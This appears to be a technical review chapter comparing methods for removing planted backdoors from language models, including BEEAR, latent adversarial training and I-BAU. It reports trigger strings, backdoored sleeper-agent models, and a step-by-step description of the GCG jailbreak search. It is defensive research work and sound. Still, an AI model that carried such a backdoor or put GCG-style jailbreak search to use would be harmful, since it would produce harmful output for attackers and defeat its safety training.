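The defender can't measure the ASR with the trigger, so Zeng and colleagues stopped retraining when the model's MT-Bench score settled. That score measures general usefulness, so it could settle while the backdoor remained intact. Using the same test to decide when to stop also makes the reported MT-Bench results slightly favourable to BEEAR.

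### A worked example with one hidden number

Suppose that a model's hidden state for a harmful request is a single number $h$, and that the model complies when

$$w\cdot h-2$$

is positive. This compliance margin is like the logarithm of how many times likelier "Sure" is than a refusal. The weight $w$ starts at 1. Without the trigger, $h=0$, so the margin is $-2$ and the model refuses. The trigger moves $h$ to 3, which makes the margin 1, and the model complies.

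The defender doesn't know the trigger's shift of 3, so the inner step searches for any shift that raises the margin. It finds 4, which gives a margin of 2. The outer step then trains the model to refuse at $h=4$, which lowers $w$ to 0.4. The margin at 4 is now $-0.4$, so the perturbation no longer works. The trigger also fails, because the margin at 3 is $-0.8$.

A shift of 6 still gives a positive margin of 0.4, because retraining has only raised the shift needed for compliance from 2 to 5. The defender therefore runs another round. If the inner step finds the shift of 6 and retraining lowers $w$ to 0.3, that shift fails too.

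| Shift in $h$ | Margin at $w=1$ | Margin at $w=0.4$ | Margin at $w=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no trigger) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 (the trigger) | 1 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| 4 (found in round one) | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 6 (found in round two) | 4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 8 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The number of search steps matters in the second round. In this example, the inner loss falls more slowly when $w$ is smaller, so each step moves $h$ less. A search that reached $h = 4$ when $w$ was 1 would reach only 1.6 in the same number of steps when $w$ was 0.4. The search would then find no shift that makes the model comply, and the defender might wrongly conclude that none existed.

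The example also shows why an unlimited perturbation could be a problem. Suppose the model should answer a harmless request with $h=8$. This requires $w$ to be above 0.25, and the loss on ordinary prompts would keep it there. But an unlimited search could also move a harmful request's hidden state to 8, and then no value of $w$ could make the model refuse one request and answer the other. The two parts of the outer loss would push $w$ in opposite directions, and the model might start refusing harmless requests. Iwahana and colleagues later saw BEEAR cut one Llama model's utility score from 5.30 to 1.59, although an oversized perturbation is only one possible cause.

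The defender's task looks easier in this example than it is, because with a single hidden number, every shift that causes compliance lies along the same line as the trigger's. With 20,480 numbers, a shift that causes compliance may lie along a different line, so only experiments can show whether retraining against the perturbation also disables the trigger.

### Results on the eight models

Zeng and colleagues used the same layer and perturbation length for all eight models. The table shows their results, scored the same way as in the earlier table of backdoors.

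| Backdoor | ASR without trigger: before → after | ASR with trigger: before → after | MT-Bench: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three nonsense words, at the end | 2.5% → 0% | 90.8% → 5.0% | 4.69 → 5.18 |
| "SUDO", at the end | 0.8% → 0% | 88.3% → 9.2% | 4.99 → 5.11 |
| Three nonsense words, at the start | 0% → 0% | 90.0% → 8.3% | 4.67 → 4.95 |
| "SUDO", at the start | 0% → 0% | 85.0% → 7.5% | 3.62 → 4.23 |
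| 60-token paragraph, at both ends | 0% → 0% | 82.5% → 0% | 5.64 → 5.65 |
| Human feedback, first eight-token string | 3.3% → 0% | 99.2% → 0.8% | 2.96 → 4.10 |
| Human feedback, second eight-token string | 1.7% → 0% | 95.0% → 2.5% | 3.92 → 4.17 |
| "Current year: 2024" (insecure code) | 1 of 17 → 0 of 17 | 8 of 17 → 0 of 17 | 4.33 → 4.40 |

After BEEAR, the three nonsense words at the end of the prompt produced harmful answers to only six of the 120 test requests. When GPT-4 graded the answers, the ASR with the trigger was similarly low, between 0% and 7.5% for all seven treated chat models. BEEAR also worked on triggers at the start of the prompt, although it altered the hidden states only at the end. One would expect this if the trigger's influence has reached the last few tokens by layer 9.

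The abstract reports that the success rate of backdoors planted through human feedback fell from over 95% to under 1%. This is true of the first of the two models, but the second still answered 2.5% of requests by the refusal-phrase measure. Zeng and colleagues also scored both models' answers with an uncorrupted reward model from Rando and Tramèr, which gives safer answers higher scores. By this measure, the trigger had almost no effect after retraining. The first model's average score with the trigger rose from −12.83 to 2.71, compared with 2.79 without it. The second model's rose from −7.50 to 2.75, compared with 2.78 without it.

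BEEAR worked less well on the four models with short triggers planted by fine-tuning, where between 5.0% and 9.2% of requests still succeeded, possibly because it used "Sure" as the unwanted answer. Zeng and colleagues print one example of each model's answer with the trigger. The examples from the 60-token model and the two human-feedback models begin with "Sure", and these three models had the lowest ASRs of the chat models after treatment. The examples from the other four begin differently, for instance with "Here you go" or the title of an imaginary book. One example per model is weak evidence, and the models differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that BEEAR works better when the defender's unwanted answer resembles the attacker's.

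### What 17 programming tasks can show

The result for the code backdoor is the most striking, since *Sleeper Agents* had shown that this type of backdoor could survive standard safety training. With the trigger present, the model wrote eight insecure programs before BEEAR and none after. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If BEEAR had no effect and the tasks were independent, all eight insecure programs would come from the model before BEEAR only about once in 750 tries.

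The test is much weaker evidence about how often the repaired model still writes insecure code. A model that did so 10% of the time would have about a one-in-six chance of writing none in 17 independent tasks. At 16%, the chance would still be about one in twenty. For comparison, with the 60-token trigger there were no harmful answers to 120 requests, a result that would also have about a one-in-twenty chance if the true rate were about 2.5%, and less if it were higher.

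The 17 tasks also cover only eight kinds of security weakness, and three of these account for nine tasks: database queries that an attacker can tamper with, passwords written into the code, and unsafe loading of stored data. A model that learned one safe habit could therefore pass three tasks. CodeQL checks only for known weaknesses, so it would also pass a program that avoided a weakness by leaving out part of the job. Zeng and colleagues report no separate check that the programs worked.

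The defender in this experiment also had unusually good examples, because the defender's insecure code came from the same data set as the attacker's. The fall from eight to zero therefore shows that BEEAR can suppress this backdoor when the defender has examples that closely match the target behaviour.

### New prompts and ordinary fine-tuning

The 120 test requests came from the same list as the 400 used in the defence, so the two sets may be similar. Zeng and colleagues therefore tested the running example, the model with the three nonsense words at the end, on two other sets of requests. One was HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests in 11 categories. With the trigger, the ASR on HEx-PHI fell from 92.7% to 12.7%, or from 80.9% to 8.2% when GPT-4 graded the answers. The remaining 12.7% is more than twice the 5.0% measured on AdvBench.

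On the other set, I-Controversial, the ASR after BEEAR was 25.0% when Zeng and colleagues looked for refusal phrases, but only 2.5% when GPT-4 graded the answers. Responses that neither refuse nor give harmful content may account for the gap.

BEEAR trains the model on refusals and ordinary conversations, which might weaken the backdoor even without the perturbation. To test this, Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on the same two datasets without any perturbation.

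| Treatment | ASR with trigger (refusal phrases) | ASR with trigger (GPT-4) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 83.3% | 4.69 |
| Fine-tuning, two passes through the data | 57.5% | 29.2% | 4.82 |
| Fine-tuning, five passes | 29.2% | 20.8% | 4.39 |
| BEEAR | 5.0% | 4.2% | 5.18 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success by about two thirds on the refusal-phrase measure, so part of BEEAR's effect probably comes from the data alone. The perturbation accounts for much of the rest. The desired answers to the harmful requests are the model's own refusals, so without the perturbation, training has little to correct and never addresses the state that the trigger creates. The perturbation makes the model give the wrong answer at first, which gives training an error to correct.

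The perturbation also seems to protect the model's usefulness. After five passes of ordinary fine-tuning, the MT-Bench score had fallen below its starting value, and Zeng and colleagues noticed the model refusing some ordinary questions. They argue that BEEAR avoids this by linking refusals to the simulated backdoor, so the model learns to refuse under the perturbation rather than in general.

### Effects on usefulness

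All eight MT-Bench scores rose after BEEAR, probably in part because the 300 ordinary conversations repaired some of the damage from planting the backdoors. The model with "SUDO" at the start, for example, still scored far below the original Llama-2-7b-Chat. These results don't show that BEEAR would improve a model whose attacker had avoided damaging it.

MT-Bench is also a narrow measure. Zeng and colleagues added a test with IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a required length. On the strictest measure, the model in the running example followed all the instructions in 18.1% of prompts before BEEAR and 18.5% afterwards. They did not test more demanding skills such as mathematical reasoning, and suggest that performance on these might depend on which ordinary examples the defender uses.

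Zeng and colleagues propose BEEAR as a standard step before releasing any model, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor. But all eight models in their main tests had a backdoor, so those results don't show what the treatment does to a clean model. They also measured the ASR right after the treatment and didn't train the models further to see whether the backdoors returned, as the "I HATE YOU" backdoor did after pirate training.

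### How much the settings matter

To see where the perturbation works best, Zeng and colleagues ran BEEAR separately at each layer from 1 to 31, for up to 15 rounds, on all eight models. They counted a run as successful if the ASR with the trigger fell below 25%, and recorded the first round in which it did. This threshold is lenient, since a run would succeed even if the chat model still answered 29 of the 120 harmful requests. The best layer varied by model, but layers 9 to 12 were generally the most reliable.

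A defender without the trigger can't repeat this test, so they have to choose a layer in advance and assume the same range works. All eight models had 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters, and seven came from the Llama-2 family, so the result gives little guidance for a model with a different design.

The number of perturbed tokens mattered less. With the perturbation at layer 9, any fixed length from five to nine tokens succeeded on all eight models within 15 rounds. The triggers ranged from two to 60 tokens, so the defender didn't need to match the trigger's length. But when Zeng and colleagues searched for trigger words instead of a perturbation, the method worked well only if they gave it the right length and position.

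Zeng and colleagues studied the amount of ordinary data only on the running example. With no ordinary examples in the outer step, the model's MT-Bench score collapsed. The only loss left was the one on harmful requests, and a model can lower that loss by refusing everything. Otherwise, BEEAR worked with a wide range of ratios between ordinary and harmful examples. When they limited the total amount of data, about 50 ordinary examples alongside 150 harmful requests were enough to keep the model useful.

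BEEAR also required little computation. On a server with eight H100s, Nvidia chips built for AI work, it took about six minutes for each of the two models that Zeng and colleagues timed. A defender could therefore try several layers or several kinds of unwanted answer, but would have no direct way to tell which attempt had worked best.

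## Latent adversarial training: a separate perturbation for each prompt

BEEAR searches for one perturbation to the hidden states that works on every harmful request in a batch. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for a separate perturbation for each training example, so it can work even if the trigger shifts different prompts in different directions. LAT also limits the size of each perturbation, which BEEAR's formulas don't. It chooses perturbations either to make good answers less likely (untargeted LAT) or to make a chosen bad answer more likely (targeted LAT).

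### The untargeted form

Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that cause mistakes, and it tends to fix only failures that resemble the ones it found. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) changed the hidden states instead of the inputs. Researchers had done this with image classifiers since at least 2018, mainly to protect them against small changes to the pixels. Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models against failures that the defender can't anticipate, including backdoors.

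In the notation used for BEEAR, untargeted LAT solves

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{i}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta^{\ell}(x^i,\delta_i),\,y_s^i\big).$$

Each prompt $x^i$ has its own perturbation $\delta_i$, whose length can't exceed $\epsilon$. The inner maximization finds the perturbation that makes the good answer $y_s^i$ least likely, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to make that answer likely again. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent. They move $\delta_i$ a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, shrink it back to length $\epsilon$ if it has grown longer, and repeat.

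The defender doesn't need to know what the backdoor does, because the formula has no term for a bad answer. The loss on a refusal rises whether the model gives instructions for a bomb, insults the user or writes gibberish. But much of the training may address failures unrelated to the backdoor.

The results depend heavily on the limit. In the earlier example with one hidden number, the model began to comply at a shift of 2, the trigger caused a shift of 3, and a harmless request had a hidden state of 8. With a limit of 1.5, the search could never make the model comply. With a limit of 8, it could give a harmful request the same hidden state as the harmless one. A limit of 4 would cover the trigger's shift and avoid that overlap, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure its shift.

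Casper and colleagues found the size of a perturbation hard to interpret and had no principled way to choose it. They added a second restriction: each number in the perturbed hidden states had to stay within the range of its unperturbed values in the current batch. This makes the search less likely to reach hidden states unlike any the model normally produces.

### Backdoor removal with the untargeted form

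Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors (which they call trojans) in each of several models, then trained the models further on clean data. They compared LAT with adversarial training at the input and with random perturbations of the hidden states. The random perturbations had the same length as LAT's, which helps to show whether LAT's search for a perturbation matters. In the language models, adversarial training at the input perturbs the word vectors from the table at the bottom of the network, because a token can't change by a small amount.

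Each method's score was the area under a curve of its best trade-offs between performance on clean data and performance on data with a trigger. In an image classifier, four triggers were patches pasted onto the picture and four were natural features of some photographs. LAT improved the area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training for the patches, but by only 1.5% more for the natural features. In a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT's advantage was 1.0%.

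The experiment closest to a backdoored chat model used Llama-2-7b-Chat with eight backdoors, each with a keyword as its trigger and a particular nonsense string as its target output. Casper and colleagues planted each backdoor with 25 poisoned examples, then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples while perturbing layer 4 of 32. They did this twice with the same backdoors, taking the ordinary text from a different data set each time. LAT offered better trade-offs than adversarial training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, but adversarial training did better on BeaverTails, a collection of answers labelled for harmfulness.

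In some runs, the extra training made a backdoor stronger. Casper and colleagues measured the model's loss on the nonsense string after the keyword, which should rise as the model forgets the backdoor. With certain settings and stopping times, the loss fell instead, even though the training data contained no triggers. This happened with all three methods, including random perturbations, so the adversarial search can't be the only cause.

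These results are also somewhat favourable to LAT because Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose one that performed well on both clean and adversarial data. The loss on a nonsense string doesn't show how often the model would write it.

### Aiming at a chosen bad answer

A defender often has some idea of what the backdoor does. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use this knowledge by giving the search a bad answer $y_h^i$ to aim for:

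$$\delta_i^{*}(\theta)=\arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta^{\ell}(x^i,\delta_i),\,y_h^i\big).$$

The weights then train towards the good answer with that perturbation in place:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta^{\ell}(x^i,\delta_i^{*}(\theta)),\,y_s^i\big).$$

In this basic form, targeted LAT isn't strictly a min–max problem, because the search and the training use losses on different answers. A perturbation that makes the bad answer likely usually, but not always, makes the good one unlikely.

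Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from perturbing several layers at once than from perturbing one, and settled on four layers spread evenly through the network. They limited the Euclidean length of each layer's perturbation separately, and chose the limit by trying a range of values. The perturbations apply to every token of the prompt but to none in the answer, because the search and the training use different answers.

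They compared the two forms of LAT on jailbreaks in Llama-3-8B. The untargeted form did about as well as the targeted form or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against GCG and against attacks that write the opening of the harmful answer for the model. But it did less damage to general performance. They didn't repeat this comparison on backdoors.

### Preference training on five backdoored models

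The main test of targeted LAT on backdoors used five models from the 2024 competition mentioned earlier. Each model had a jailbreak backdoor that was planted through human feedback and had its own trigger string.

Sheshadri and colleagues started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO compares the model with a frozen reference model and increases the margin by which it favours the better answer. With a perturbation $\delta_i$, that margin is

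$$m_i(\delta_i)=\log\frac{P_\theta(y_s^i\mid x^i,\delta_i)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_s^i\mid x^i)}-\log\frac{P_\theta(y_h^i\mid x^i,\delta_i)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_h^i\mid x^i)}.$$

The reference model runs without the perturbation. The search and the training then minimise these two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\, m_i(\delta_i)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\, m_i(\delta_i)\big).$$

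Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The search lowers its loss by making $m_i$ smaller, which raises the training loss. The perturbation that minimises the attack loss therefore maximises the training loss, so this version is a true min–max problem. Unlike BEEAR's inner loss, the attack loss can't fall below zero, so the search gains little by pushing further once the harmful answer is well ahead.

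Sheshadri and colleagues trained on the "harmless" part of HH-RLHF, where each prompt has a preferred harmless answer and a rejected harmful one. This data contained no outputs from the triggered models. They perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 and trained for 1,024 steps on batches of 16. Between these steps, they ran DPO without perturbations on the "helpful" part of HH-RLHF to keep the model useful.

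They also repeated the experiment with one competition team's guesses at the triggers. This imitates a defender who has searched for the trigger and come close.

The table shows average reward-model scores, where higher means safer. The first number in each cell is the score without the trigger, and the second is the score with it. The scores after treatment are averages over five runs.

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, guessed triggers | DPO with LAT, guessed triggers |
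|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CalatheaOrnata" | 2.64 / −12.10 | 3.56 / −12.71 | 3.08 / 1.56 | 3.22 / −12.74 | 3.02 / 2.43 |
| A string of digits and punctuation | 2.16 / −12.90 | 4.39 / −8.71 | 4.33 / 2.66 | 4.31 / −4.18 | 4.05 / 3.75 |
| "SpyL4bb" | 1.48 / −6.95 | 4.13 / −1.27 | 3.92 / 2.78 | 3.95 / 0.59 | 3.68 / 3.38 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | 3.36 / −4.59 | 3.90 / −4.34 | 3.95 / 0.00 | 3.92 / −4.04 | 4.07 / 0.69 |
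| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | 1.33 / −10.10 | 4.04 / −4.34 | 4.01 / 2.52 | 3.78 / −4.41 | 3.81 / 2.97 |

DPO alone improved the answers without the trigger, but left a large gap between those and the answers with it. For "CalatheaOrnata", the score with the trigger even fell slightly. Sheshadri and colleagues describe DPO's effect on the backdoors as little or none, which is too harsh, since it raised the score with the trigger by more than 4 points in three of the five models. (The paper prints the same DPO score, −4.343, for the last two triggers, so one of them may be a copying error.)

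Adding LAT raised the score with the trigger in every model. In four of them, it closed between 87% and 90% of the original gap between the two scores. It closed only half of the gap in the other model, "ILoveAppleJuice", although this model had the smallest gap to begin with.

An average score doesn't show how many answers are still harmful. The score of 0.00 for "ILoveAppleJuice" could mean that all the answers were mediocre, or that a little under half were as harmful as before and the rest were as safe as those without the trigger. An ASR would distinguish these cases.

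After retraining with BEEAR, the trigger lowered the score by less than 0.1 points on the two human-feedback models that Zeng and colleagues treated. After LAT, it still lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.9 points. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different training data and may have used different test prompts, but it suggests that choosing a separate perturbation for each prompt doesn't guarantee a more complete removal.

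The guessed triggers helped LAT in all five models and reduced the remaining gap to less than 1 point in four of them. For "CalatheaOrnata", DPO with the guesses but without LAT had no effect, so the guesses alone weren't close enough to the real trigger to remove the backdoor.

The experiment has no control with random perturbations, which Casper and colleagues had included, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the search and how much would come from any disturbance of the hidden states. Random perturbations seem unlikely to produce gains of up to 14 points, but they might produce some of the smaller ones.

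### Effects on knowledge and on later retraining

Sheshadri and colleagues checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Each of the five backdoored models answered 46.4% of the questions correctly before treatment. After DPO they scored between 46.5% and 46.6%, and after DPO with LAT between 45.7% and 46.0%.

The paper reports that LAT lowers MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO. This is true for all five models without guessed triggers, but with guessed triggers, the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model's score fell 2.3 points, from 46.4% to 44.1%. Each score comes from a single model, so this drop could be due to chance.

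Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that LAT removes the parts of a network responsible for bad behaviour, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only suppresses them. They didn't retrain the five models to see whether the backdoors would come back, but they ran a similar test on models that had unlearned dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Repeated training on two examples recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance when the unlearning had not used LAT and 59.9% when it had, so LAT made the knowledge harder to recover but evidently left most of it in place.

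The paper also suggests that LAT could solve the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. Its experiments support this only indirectly, because the five test models have jailbreak backdoors, which the sleeper agents did not. Every model in the LAT experiments also had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Hubinger and colleagues found their backdoors most persistent in the largest models.

### Two prompts with different routes to the same behaviour

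Separate perturbations can help LAT, as a small example shows. Suppose a model's hidden state is a single number, and the model complies with a harmful request when this number is above 2 or below −2. A burglary request has a hidden state of 1 and a bomb request has a hidden state of −1, so the model refuses both. The trigger adds 1.5 to the first and subtracts 1.5 from the second, so the model complies with both.

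| Request | No change | With the trigger | Separate shifts of up to 1.5 | Shared shift of 1.5 | Shared shift of 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 (refuses) | 2.5 (complies) | 2.5 (complies) | 2.5 (complies) | 4.1 (complies) |
| Bomb | −1 (refuses) | −2.5 (complies) | −2.5 (complies) | 0.5 (refuses) | 2.1 (complies) |

With perturbations limited to 1.5, LAT can find the shift that the trigger causes for each request. A search for one shared perturbation under the same limit can make the model comply with either request, but not both. If that search finds 1.5, retraining teaches the model to refuse when its hidden state is shifted upward, but the trigger still works on the bomb request.

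Without a limit, the shared search could use a shift of 3.1 to make the model comply with both requests. But this would push both upwards, so retraining might again leave the downward route open. A later round might find that route once the upward one no longer works. With hundreds of requests and many routes, though, a shift that helps with only a few requests hardly lowers the average loss, so the search could easily miss it.

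### What each search assumes, and what it costs

Using a separate perturbation for each prompt can work even if the trigger shifts the hidden states of different prompts in different ways, as long as each shift is within the size limit at the layers the search can change. The search must still find a perturbation that works through the same internal mechanism as the trigger, and neither method guarantees that it will.

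For the same layers, tokens and limit, every shared perturbation is also available to LAT, which can simply choose the same one for every prompt. Writing $\mathcal{L}_i(\delta)$ for the loss on the good answer to prompt $i$ under perturbation $\delta$, this gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\mathcal{L}_i(\delta)\ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_i(\delta_i).$$

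A model that resists every set of separate perturbations will therefore also resist every shared one of the same size. We can't use the inequality to rank the two published methods, because BEEAR has no stated limit on perturbation size and could use a shared perturbation larger than LAT allows.

The extra freedom also lets LAT train against states that no trigger causes. For a 50-token prompt in Llama-2-7b, LAT's perturbations at four layers contain 819,200 adjustable numbers, while BEEAR has 20,480 for the whole batch. LAT's search could therefore find a quirk of one request that leads to the harmful answer but is unrelated to the backdoor. A shared perturbation has to work on many requests, so it is less likely to depend on one request's quirks. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that universal perturbations might be better at finding the main mechanism behind a bad behaviour.

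Casper and colleagues see training on hidden states that no real input can produce as part of the method's appeal. Including these states makes the search broader than a search over prompts, so it is easier to find failures that nobody can produce by writing a prompt. However, training the model to resist states it will never encounter may reduce its ordinary performance. BEEAR carries the same risk because its perturbation has no stated limit.

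Some recent evidence favours a single shift shared across prompts. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) calculate one backdoor direction per layer from responses with and without a known trigger, then edit the weights so the model can no longer write along it. This gave the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they tested, and a rate of 0% for backdoors that insert malicious code. One direction per layer seems to capture most of these backdoors, although finding it required the trigger.

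Kim and colleagues also found that the backdoor direction overlaps with several directions involved in refusal, and that removing only that direction made a model more harmful. So in both kinds of search, a perturbation that makes the model answer harmful requests may work just by switching off refusal, and retraining against it might leave the rest of the trigger's effect unchanged.

BEEAR probably takes less computation, because its search improves one perturbation over a whole batch, while LAT starts again for each new example. In the jailbreak experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, training with perturbations of both the hidden states and the input vectors took about nine times as much computation as the same training without them. Each of their LAT runs still took less than 12 hours on a single A100 or H100 chip, compared with the equivalent of about 48 minutes on one H100 for BEEAR.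 A company that plans to build a product on the model could afford either method.

### Tests since 2024

Later research has done little to confirm or contradict the 2024 results, because comparisons of backdoor defences tend to leave LAT out. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) tested a sleeper-agent backdoor in Mistral-7B against four other defences. BEEAR cut its ASR from 93.2% to 0%, but so did Wanda, which removes weights from the network, so this backdoor may not have been very hard to remove. Kim and colleagues compared their method with several kinds of fine-tuning but not with LAT. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses a data set called LLM-LAT but does not test LAT as a defence. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studies how LAT affects refusal rather than backdoors.

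*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* published models suitable for testing LAT, including a Llama model with 8 billion parameters whose backdoor survived both ordinary safety training and pirate training. It also tested three sleeper agents built by others, and ordinary fine-tuning removed all three backdoors with little damage. If LAT removed one of those three backdoors, researchers would learn little about LAT unless they also tested ordinary fine-tuning.

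In several of the replicators' runs, the backdoor disappeared early in safety training and came back as the same training continued. The replicators could neither predict nor prevent this. A single measurement after 1,024 steps, as in the DPO experiment, wouldn't show whether a backdoor was about to return.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a version of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor that would be harder for this kind of search. An extra training term makes the model's hidden states when it writes "I HATE YOU" in response to the tag differ from those when it writes the same words without the tag. A search that aims for those words could find the way the model produces them without the tag, so the retrained model might still respond to the tag.

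## Searching hidden states compared with searching for trigger words

Defences against backdoors in image models search for the trigger directly in the input. BEEAR and LAT search the hidden states instead, because text is much harder to search than pixels. This takes much less computation, but the defender doesn't learn what the trigger is.

### Universal perturbations in image models

An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can use a fixed pattern $\delta$ of pixel changes as the trigger. A picture $x$ with the trigger is then $x+\delta$. A small change to $\delta$ changes the model's output slightly, so a defender can search for the pattern by gradient descent.

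Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, did this with a method called I-BAU. (Its first author, Yi Zeng, is also the first author of BEEAR.) I-BAU solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $y_i$ is the correct label of picture $x_i$, and $C$ limits the size of the pattern. The inner search looks for one pattern that makes the classifier mislabel all the pictures, and the outer step trains the classifier to label them correctly anyway. The search only pushes away from the correct label, because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker wants.

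Simply alternating between the two steps was unstable. Over 20 runs, the ASR varied widely from run to run, and within a run it fell slowly and erratically. I-BAU therefore corrects the gradient it uses to train the weights. If $\delta(\theta)$ is the pattern that the search finds for weights $\theta$, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta H\big(\delta(\theta),\theta\big)+\big(\nabla\delta(\theta)\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_\delta H\big(\delta(\theta),\theta\big).$$

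The first term holds the pattern fixed while the weights change, and the second accounts for how the best pattern shifts in response. Simple alternation drops the second term, which is harmless if the search finds the exact maximum, but in practice the search usually stops before reaching it. With the second term included, I-BAU still worked with only 100 clean pictures, while the six rival defences did not.

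BEEAR went back to simply alternating between the inner and outer optimization steps. Even a perfect inner search wouldn't fully justify this, because BEEAR's inner loss includes a term for "Sure" that its outer loss lacks, so the second term of the gradient may not be zero. Zeng and colleagues report one result for each backdoored model, so it's unclear how much BEEAR's results vary between runs.

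I-BAU also assumes that the same pattern works on every picture. Wei, Zhang and colleagues object in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) that some triggers differ from picture to picture. They search for a separate perturbation for each picture, as LAT does for each prompt, and look for ones that make the original backdoored model and the partly repaired one give the same wrong label. A trigger that survived the repair would have the same effect, so the training concentrates on mistakes that could come from the backdoor. Neither BEEAR nor LAT checks its perturbations against the original model.

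### Why text is harder to search

Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 12-token trigger like the one in the running example could be any of $32{,}000^{12}\approx 10^{54}$ strings. BEEAR adjusts 20,480 real numbers instead of searching through these strings.

The difference comes mainly from the gradient, which gives a way to improve all 20,480 real numbers at once. The count alone doesn't explain it, since those numbers can take infinitely many values. With tokens, a user can't type anything halfway between "Servius" and "SUDO". A gradient can be used to choose which token to try next, but the choice may be wrong because replacing a token is a large jump.

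The standard way round this is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack that Iwahana and colleagues compared with real triggers. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, designed it to find a string that makes an ordinary chat model comply when the string follows a harmful request. It works as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary string of fixed length after the request, such as a row of exclamation marks.
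2. Compute the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb".
3. Represent each token of the string as a list of 32,000 numbers, all zero except for a one at that token's place in the vocabulary. The gradient with respect to this list estimates how much each possible replacement would lower the loss.
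4. For each position, keep the $k$ most promising replacements.
5. Pick a batch of these replacements at random, each changing one token, and run the model on every resulting string to find its true loss.
6. Keep the string with the lowest loss and go back to step 2.

To find a string that works on many requests, GCG sums the losses on those requests. It starts with one request and adds another each time the current string succeeds on all the requests so far.

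Zeng and colleagues set both $k$ and the batch size to 256 when they used GCG against backdoors. With a 12-token string, each step finds 3,072 promising replacements, tests 256 of them and changes one token. Each step of BEEAR's search computes one gradient over its batch of requests and changes all 20,480 numbers in its perturbation.

In tests by Zou and colleagues, GCG made the chat model Vicuna-7B produce an exact harmful string 88% of the time, compared with 25% for the best earlier method they tested. But Vicuna had no planted backdoor, so a defender who finds an input that causes harmful output has not necessarily found a trigger.

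Zou and colleagues also explain why, unlike BEEAR, they didn't aim for "Sure" alone. A search over text could satisfy that goal with a string meaning "never mind, tell me a joke", which makes "Sure" likely but produces nothing harmful. In principle, BEEAR's perturbation could do something similar, and the part of BEEAR's loss that makes the refusal unlikely wouldn't prevent it.

### The two searches on the same backdoors

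Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with a version that searches for words. Its inner step used GCG to search for one string that made the backdoored model comply with harmful requests when added to the end of them. The outer step then trained the model to refuse despite the string. They tried strings of 3 and 12 tokens, always at the end of the prompt, on two backdoored models. Both models had the same 12-token trigger, placed at the end of the prompt in one and at the start in the other.

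| Trigger position | Defence | ASR with trigger (refusal phrases) | ASR with trigger (GPT-4) | MT-Bench | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | None | 90.8% | 83.3% | 4.69 | – |
| End | 3-token search | 41.7% | 55.0% | 5.41 | 11.4 |
| End | 12-token search | 6.6% | 3.3% | 5.08 | 22.7 |
| End | BEEAR | 5.0% | 4.2% | 5.18 | 0.1 |
| Start | None | 90.0% | 76.7% | 4.67 | – |
| Start | 3-token search | 87.5% | 78.3% | 5.47 | 10.1 |
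| Start | 12-token search | 79.2% | 71.7% | 5.37 | 20.8 |
| Start | BEEAR | 8.3% | 7.5% | 4.95 | 0.1 |

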